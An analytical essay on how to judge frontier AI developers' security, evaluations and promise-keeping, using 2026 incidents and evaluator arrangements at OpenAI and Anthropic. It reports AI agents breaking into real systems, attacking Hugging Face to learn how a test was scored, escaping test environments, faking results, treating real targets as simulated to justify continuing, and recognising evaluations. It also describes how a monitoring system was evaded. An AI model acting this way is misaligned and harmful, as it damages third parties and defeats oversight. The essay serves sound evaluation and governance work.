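OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three cases of Claude models breaking into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside testing partner's environment was connected to it by mistake. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site took it down.

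Anthropic called this a failure of operational security but said that its internal defences were not involved, because the tests took place on a partner's systems. That distinction matters little to an assessor, because a candidate that lets contractors run its most capable models is only as secure as those contractors. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers' security to match the company's own.

In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic also withdrew part of its original explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it thought the models had been reckless and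 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic gave METR wide access for an independent investigation.

The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, noted in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair for the period before July. Anthropic has since built software that blocks such behaviour as it happens, and reports that the software catches it reliably. But a separate tool that reviews records afterwards would have missed the worst case, because the model's reasoning led the tool to classify the targets as simulated.

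### Scoring a company that reports its failures

A developer that has reported no incidents may not have looked for them, so an assessor that only counted incidents could wrongly favour it over OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry. As the head of Anthropic, he could have gained from treating the attack as OpenAI's problem alone, though Anthropic had incidents to explain too.

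The public hears of a failure from the developer only if the failure happens and the developer notices and discloses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a secure developer has a 30 per cent chance of a serious failure in a year, notices 80 per cent of failures and discloses 90 per cent of those it notices, which gives it a 22 per cent chance of reporting one. An insecure developer has a 60 per cent chance of a failure but notices only 30 per cent and discloses only 30 per cent of those, so its chance of reporting one is about 5 per cent. A report is then evidence that the developer is secure, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and silence is slight evidence that it is not, with a ratio of 0.83.

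The result reverses if both developers are equally good at noticing and disclosing failures. The insecure one then reports twice as many, and a report has a ratio of 0.5. So an assessor must know how hard a candidate looks for failures before it can tell whether a report counts for or against the candidate.

A disclosure is better evidence of candour when the developer could have stayed silent. OpenAI probably could not have kept its part in the attack secret for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and its investigators had found traces of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI deserves more credit for the detail it published later and for inviting METR in while its own investigation was under way. It had also described a separate case, in which a model escaped from a test environment, a day before it admitted its part in the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused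 by one of its models* (2026) noted. Anthropic could more easily have stayed silent, because the two victims it first reached had not noticed anything. Its disclosure is therefore stronger evidence of candour, although it started looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

A developer can be admirably honest about its security failures and still be too insecure to receive anyone's model weights. An assessor should use disclosure mainly to decide how far to believe what a candidate reports about itself. It should judge the security separately, and treat failures as especially serious if they recur after a supposed repair, as OpenAI's did within days.

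A candidate that reports no incidents should have to show how it searched. It could state how many test runs it reviewed and whether it included its contractors' runs, which Anthropic's first search covered only in part. Inspectors could also plant harmless imitation incidents in the candidate's records and count how many it finds. Its report of no incidents would be reassuring if it found 9 out of 10, but the assessor would learn very little from that report if it found only 2.

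## What do published evaluations and outside evaluators prove?

Most of what an assessor can read about a candidate's models comes from the candidate, and the more the candidate controls a test, the less the assessor can learn from a good result. A developer that tests its own model, writes the system card and picks the publication date controls every step. An outside tester takes over some of these steps. An embedded evaluator, who has continuing, employee-like access inside the company, takes over more, and a government could in principle take over nearly all of them.

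### What a system card can establish

A developer testing its own model chooses the version, the tests, the number of attempts and the results that go into the system card. It also chooses the set-up, and OpenAI has pointed out that performance now depends on the environment and tools around a model as well as on the model itself. A developer could therefore honestly report that its model had failed a dangerous task, even though a tester with better tools would have seen it succeed.

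Bad news in a system card is easier to believe than good news. If a developer reports that its model can carry out cyberattacks, the developer has shown that the ability exists, and will probably have to pay for safeguards as a result. A report that the model can't carry them out shows only that the developer's own testers could not get it to.

Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue from test results and other evidence that a model is safe enough. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report where Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would lead to a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options.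 Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

An assessor who read only Anthropic's report could have reached the right answer for poor reasons, and the same reasoning might fail on a more capable model. Anthropic deserves some credit because it gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR expected it to revise the public version.

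### Outside tests on the developer's terms

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For o3, the testers included METR, the British and American governments' AI institutes, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outsiders early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and final release candidates. It reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

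Outside evaluators in such an arrangement design the tests, which is a real improvement on a developer's own evaluations. But the developer still decides which version of the model they test and for how long, and OpenAI also judged which findings were relevant. Rivals can test on similar terms, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025.

METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of a single release, which is closer to what an assessor needs. METR still needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public facts.

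Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains what a test of the finished model misses. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. And a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

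### Why good behaviour proves less than bad behaviour

That last problem is central to a position paper by Seth and Sankarapu (2026), *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argued that laws and codes increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, but most available evidence comes from watching models in tests. A model that hides an objective whenever it is tested leaves the same record as a model that never had one. In that case, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an assessor should ignore it.

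Seth and Sankarapu accepted that tests of behaviour work well for narrower questions, such as whether a model is biased or has a particular ability. For harder questions, they compared the access needed to produce the evidence each law calls for with the access outside testers routinely have, and called the shortfall the "audit gap". They found this gap in all seven of their main cases, which include the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53.

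Recent models often recognise tests. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, though it does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

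The argument is strongest if the model never slips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a hidden objective behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves in 10 per cent of other cases. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of cases, it misbehaves in 0.4 per cent overall and has a 67 per cent chance of passing 100 cases. If a sound model would always pass, a clean record is only about 1.5 times as likely from a sound model as from this one. Over 1,000 cases, this model's chance of a clean record falls below 2 per cent, so a clean record is about 55 times as likely from a sound model, which would be excellent evidence.

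That second figure is probably too optimistic because it assumes the cases are independent. Testers tend to build cases in similar ways, so whatever reveals one as a test is likely to reveal many others. The paper is still too strict in treating such tests as worthless for these questions, but nobody can say how much they are worth without knowing how often the model would slip.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse. Some of the Claude models that broke into real systems apparently mistook them for simulations, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored. A bad test result can therefore overstate how dangerous a model would be in ordinary use, though few people would want to assume that it does.

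#### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu proposed adding evidence from a model's internal workings. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In one study they cited, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If probes worked equally well on a candidate's model, an honest response would be about 20 to 99 times as likely as a deceptive one to go unflagged.

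But the researchers in that study knew which responses were deceptive, so they could train and check the probes. Nobody has such labels for an objective that a model has hidden from everyone. Seth and Sankarapu conceded that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone. They also cited a contest to find a model's hidden objective, in which teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without them. The losing team also had no access to the data, so the contest is weaker evidence for the tools than it seems.

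The paper's account of the law is open to challenge. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and the paper acknowledges that a company may be able to satisfy a statute by vouching for itself. So California does not really require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. The paper also judged testers' access by the voluntary agreements that were usual in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. Since then, two developers have given evaluators much more access.

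### Evaluators inside the company

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR found that changing a single setting caused the software to misclassify agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so an outsider testing the finished model would almost certainly have missed it.

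METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI that summer was more restricted. Charnock and colleagues noted that the investigators could not query the model involved in the Hugging Face attack or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei wrote that the evaluators would report incidents, help assess how the company trains models, and check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments. The precedent was banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Altman also promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

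In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work under these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI started its first phase of embedded assessments on 16 November, with four organisations. The terms appear in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and in the evaluators' announcements, several of which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

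| Evaluator | What it studies at OpenAI | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its researchers use their own software to analyse model internals |
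| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected tests and transcripts |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can set its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitoring again.

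#### Access

These evaluators will see things that no outside tester of a released model could, such as how a model changed during training. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so an assessor will at least be able to see where the gaps are.

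Limited access to staff is a larger problem. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

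The rule on conversations greatly limits what an assessor can learn. Charnock and colleagues expected that staff might tell an on-site evaluator about worries they had never raised with managers, but few will do so if OpenAI has to know first. The rule is especially unfortunate because OpenAI has just fired its technical contact for METR in a dispute over what he had told METR.

Anthropic's offer of "employee-like" access is broader on paper, but the term could describe a junior engineer's access or a research director's. An assessor comparing the two companies should therefore look at what evaluators have actually seen. Charnock and colleagues suggested a usable definition: the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, with a stated reason for every refusal.

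#### Payment, conflicts and cooling-off periods

Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic but used Anthropic's models for free. Working without payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one, because an evaluator that annoys the developer may lose the access that makes its work valuable.

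Unlike the other three, Goodfire produces findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The refusal counts in favour of Goodfire's independence, but an assessor should still treat its work as help with OpenAI's safety research and rely on the other three for judgments about OpenAI.

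Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Under OpenAI's protocols, evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and observe cooling-off periods. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. Screening for security is reasonable, but a developer could also use it to keep out a known critic.

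A cooling-off period can help protect a developer's secrets by making evaluators wait before joining a competitor. It can also make them wait before joining the developer they evaluated, which gives them less reason to please it. American law imposes the second kind of wait on certain senior bank examiners, who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. An assessor will care mostly about this kind, so it should check which jobs a candidate's rule covers.

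#### What evaluators may publish

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

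Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to similar redactions, but it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is the most damaging restriction in the four arrangements, because OpenAI's experimental models caused the Hugging Face attack and a developer's most dangerous model is usually one it has not released. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete findings, so OpenAI's foundation will learn about internal models even if rivals and the public do not.

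OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). This delay is sensible for a flaw that attackers could use. It would matter less to an assessor with a decision to make if the evaluator could reveal at once that it had found something serious.

#### Disputes

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or approach the committee directly. Every step is within OpenAI or its foundation. Charnock and colleagues recommended that evaluators should eventually be able to take serious unresolved concerns to a government body. Until then, an evaluator's main recourse is to make its concerns public.

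An evaluation agreement could include an exit clause, which would let the developer being evaluated withdraw before anyone published the findings. A candidate with such a clause could invite evaluators at little risk, so a developer deciding whether to help it would learn hardly anything from the invitation.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most thorough public example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This matters for the assist clause because a developer whose models improve faster each year could come within two years of AGI well before its rivals expect it.

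Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August and held about fifteen interviews. They saw internal benchmark scores, computing use, staff numbers and records of how Anthropic used AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that they also saw forecasts for a future model.

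#### The estimate

METR concluded that, on tasks with clear goals, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

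When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but stressed how uncertain this was.

#### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold details that might speed up the work of "other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, state that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list in general terms what it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz regretted that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, because METR's conclusion that nothing obvious would stop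 further acceleration depends on that analysis.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. In the race model described earlier, teams that know one another's capabilities take fewer precautions, and revealing how to speed up research would be worse still. But the assessor is one of the "other AI developers" from whom Anthropic most wants to withhold the evidence, so it has to decide whether to trust METR. The two companies could jointly appoint someone to read the full version and answer a few agreed questions, such as whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions.

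An assessor should also ask how much of what it was shown METR could verify. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) warned that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. Eleven weeks on site and interviews with staff make deception harder, because more people would have to keep their stories consistent, but they do not rule it out.

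#### The August risk report

On 5 November, alongside the assessment, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August 2026 report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, in an amended filing for investors, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall pace.

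In this case METR publicly challenged its host, Anthropic, on a question that mattered, and Anthropic soon changed its position, though it didn't attribute the change to METR. This is better evidence about Anthropic than any number of favourable reviews, because it suggests that METR was willing to criticise and that Anthropic was willing to let it. The estimate of doubled progress is a weaker sign of candour, because Anthropic was about to sell shares and investors may well have regarded faster progress as good news.

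In the earlier example, letting an auditor publish without approval had a likelihood ratio of 4. Anthropic's arrangement should have a lower ratio because Anthropic could withhold evidence, though it could not hide that it had done so. An assessor could reasonably refuse to rely on any evaluation whose author is not allowed to describe the restrictions on it.

### Government tests and the new state laws

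A government tester doesn't depend on a developer for money or future contracts. The British institute tests leading models before and after release, and the UK government says that developers use the findings to strengthen their safeguards. But early access is voluntary, so a developer can refuse it or hand over a less capable version. The government also decides what to publish, and may withhold findings for security reasons. For now, an embedded evaluator will often see more than a government does, so an assessor should probably give the embedded evaluator's findings more weight.

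Governments can also have interests of their own. Seth and Sankarapu thought that the British and American institutes had moved away from checking for catastrophic risk, and noted that Britain's replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025. The British institute's work on test recognition suggests that it was still interested in catastrophic risk after the name change.

Three American states now give developers legal duties that an assessor can use:

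- **California.** Under SB 53, large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.
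- **New York.** The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reported that from 1 January 2027 developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.
- **Illinois.** SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers their use of outside assessors. It also requires an annual independent audit, starting in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, no other state had yet required one.

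These laws make it harder for developers to stay silent, but complying with them does little to distinguish a candidate. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under SB 53, to meet "baseline legal requirements". California's summaries about internal use would interest an assessor more. Developers submit them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, not to rivals, but a candidate could send the assessor a copy.

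Illinois comes closest to requiring what an assessor needs, but its auditors will check whether a developer has complied with the law, and a developer with an undemanding framework could comply easily. Charnock and colleagues proposed extending embedded assessments to cover the protection of model weights and any future commitments to slow down, both of which would help an assessor more than a compliance audit. An assessor that has to decide before 2028 will have to ask the candidate to give evaluators access voluntarily.

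## What does a record of kept and broken promises show?

A candidate that voluntarily gives evaluators access can later withdraw it. Before relying on any promise, including a promise of access, an assessor can check whether the candidate kept its earlier ones.

### How to read a record

The assessor should first list the promises, with their exact wording and dates, and only then find out what happened to them. If it starts from the outcomes, it will mostly find the failures that journalists covered and the successes that the company advertised. It should also work from saved copies, because developers sometimes change a document without changing its name. *Silent Revision*, a study of changes to safety frameworks, found nine cases of this, and in two of them the commitments changed materially.

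Many promises are never tested. Suppose a candidate has made 20. Twelve covered situations that never arose, and it kept five that required almost no sacrifice. The other three required a substantial sacrifice. The candidate could truthfully say that it had broken only two of its 20 promises, but it kept only one of those three.

Promises that are hard to keep deserve the most weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fit developers keep 80 per cent of these promises and unfit developers keep 30 per cent. A kept promise then has a likelihood ratio of 2.7 (80/30) and a broken one has a ratio of 0.29 (20/70), so one broken promise outweighs one kept promise. If 98 per cent of fit developers and 95 per cent of unfit ones keep an easy promise, keeping it is almost no evidence of fitness. Breaking it is still evidence of unfitness, with a ratio of 0.4 (2/5), because a developer that breaks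 a promise it could easily have kept is probably not paying attention.

A developer that has promised very little will have broken few promises. The assessor therefore has to compare how much each candidate promised as well as how much it delivered.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt at a full count of kept and broken promises. It covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from seven companies in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nine more companies had signed by July 2024, but xAI had not. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked all 16 companies against them, using only what each company had published itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company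 on every indicator. They agreed 76 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements with their colleagues.

OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67 per cent, the average was 53, and Apple came last with 13. The worst results concerned the protection of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none had full marks.)

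These scores measure published evidence of compliance, not compliance itself. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public document, and a company may have good reasons not to publish how it protects its weights. The method can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of them made no models that produce either. An assessor should leave out promises that do not apply to a company instead of counting them as kept.

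Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the companies had changed anything because of the commitments. All 16 satisfied the indicator on reporting what their models can do, but a company would want to advertise that anyway. Only Google and Inflection satisfied the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams. OpenAI's first place is therefore fairly weak evidence that it keeps promises that go against its interests.

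### Seoul, and the frameworks that followed

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them. The British technology secretary said that leading companies had also committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

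Anyone can check the first promise, and twelve developers published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit. The second promise is much harder to check because each company decides for itself what counts as sufficient. It sets out that decision in its framework, so it can make the promise easier to keep by rewriting the framework.

*Silent Revision* measures how often developers do this without saying so. The study collected every retrievable public version of the twelve frameworks and whatever each developer had published to explain its revisions. It compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and recorded whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. It then checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

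Developers had explained eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. For 64 per cent of the changes, a reader of the explanation would not have learned what had changed and in which direction. That figure includes cases where the developer mentioned only the general type of commitment. In 30 per cent of cases, the developer did not mention even the type.

| Developer | Revisions compared | Commitments weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly announced |
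|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No explanation published |

The table is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, the only developer that published marked-up copies showing every edit. It did so for five other revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in which it did not clearly announce 58 of the 86 changes.

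Some of the unannounced changes are important. Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It removed the number and reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI replaced its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" with a clause that left outside evaluation to its own discretion, and did not mention the change in its list of twelve revisions.

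Of the commitments in the earlier version that changed, 75 per cent became weaker, disappeared or moved. This figure leaves out 173 new commitments, a third of which Meta added in a single revision. If all 173 count as improvements, the share falls to 48 per cent, so the study does not establish that frameworks are getting weaker overall. It is more troubling that developers failed to announce weakenings clearly more often than strengthenings (70 per cent against 52 per cent).

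A serious limitation of the study is that its author was the only human who coded the changes. The other coders were all Claude models, made by one of the companies under study. They often disagreed with the author about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly, but on a sample of 50 cases the overall results moved by only a few points. The paper makes no claim about motives, since the staff who write such explanations may simply be proudest of what they added.

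### The promises to pause

Some early frameworks included a promise to stop if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated such promises, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, but the companies' own documents largely support its reviewers' claim.

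In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It retained a narrower promise to delay development if it was ahead of other developers and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

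OpenAI gave a similar reason in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It added that it would announce any such change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, raised the possibility of pausing development. In the 2025 version, the company stressed that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's revision is harder to characterise because it added many commitments while weakening others.

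Competition is therefore the main reason these companies have given, and it is a real one. In the game Askell and colleagues describe, cutting corners is rational for a company that doubts its rivals will be careful. But a promise that lapses when rivals are careless gives little protection in a race, which is when an assessor would most want it kept.

Anthropic's narrower promise suits the assist clause better than it first appears, because Anthropic would be more likely to have the lead that the promise requires if a close rival stopped competing and helped it. The assessor would still depend on Anthropic to decide whether it was ahead and whether the risk was significant. Before giving any help, the assessor could ask Anthropic to let an outside body make both judgments.

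None of these companies had publicly reached the point where its original promise required a long pause, so the promises they withdrew had never been tested. Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it, but the difference is smaller when the company is close to having to act on it. Anthropic changed its policy only two months before its security team warned that its defences were falling behind, so the old promise might soon have become very hard to keep.

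### Computing power and the word "safely"

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. Ten months later it dissolved the team responsible for that research. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power. Former staff told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as at least 20 per cent for safety work across the whole company, which is a much easier target because it can include routine product testing.

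This promise had a number and a deadline, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept it because the company has not published how much computing power it had or how much the team used. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could argue that it still has time. An assessor with access to the company's usage records could check in a few days. The most likely explanation for what happened is that keeping the promise would have left less computing power for products. This counts heavily against OpenAI because the company chose the figure.

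OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement has received more attention than it deserves. Gioino reported that every earlier tax filing had included the word, but Willison found that OpenAI added it only in 2022. Versions before then did refer to "safe" AI. The new, shorter wording also appears in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI said its words had changed "to serve the same goal".

Keeping the word "safely" would have required nothing of OpenAI, and a careless company could easily have kept it. The same edit removed a phrase describing OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That deletion is more informative, because the company was raising billions of dollars from investors who expected a return. Ebrahim reasonably objects that boards are harder to hold to a goal their mission does not mention, but the agreements with California and Delaware now do more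 to bind OpenAI's directors on safety than the word did.

### Restraint that cost something

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth up to $200 million, only about 1 per cent of the company's revenue for the first half of 2026. The larger risk was the department's "supply chain risk" label, which could lead defence contractors to stop using Claude as well. Officials had threatened Anthropic with the label before the company gave its final answer.

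The refusal also helped Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps within days, and accepting the department's terms would have upset many of the company's staff. But Anthropic could not have counted on new customers, and it was defying a government that could badly harm it. Among the five companies, this is probably the best evidence of restraint despite a risk of serious harm to the company. It concerns what customers may do with a model, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic is "value-aligned" than that it is "safety-conscious". An overall percentage of promises kept would hide that Anthropic held firm on one kind of promise and gave way on the other.

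Restricted releases, such as Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, are more ambiguous evidence. For example, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months in 2019, when it had no product to sell and therefore little to lose.

Google's case is more instructive. It had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from general release, partly out of concern for its reputation. Google gave up a lead by waiting, but caution was also in its interest, because an unreliable chatbot could have damaged its profitable search business. That changed once ChatGPT became popular, and Google released its own chatbot, Bard, within four months of ChatGPT's launch.

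#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training twice since its agents attacked Hugging Face. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026 the company disclosed a two-week pause in some training, which it said was meant to ensure the technology's safety. By then OpenAI had resumed part of the work but kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold. It had seen signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework, a level that calls for stricter protections. The August pause may therefore be a rare case of a developer following its framework even though this delayed its own work.

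The second pause began on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

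Four weeks is a long time for OpenAI. Its operating loss for the second quarter was reportedly $12.3 billion, or nearly $1 billion a week, and some investors were already disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. Its new monitoring also takes extra computing power on every run, which OpenAI estimated at about a fifth of what the monitored model activity uses.

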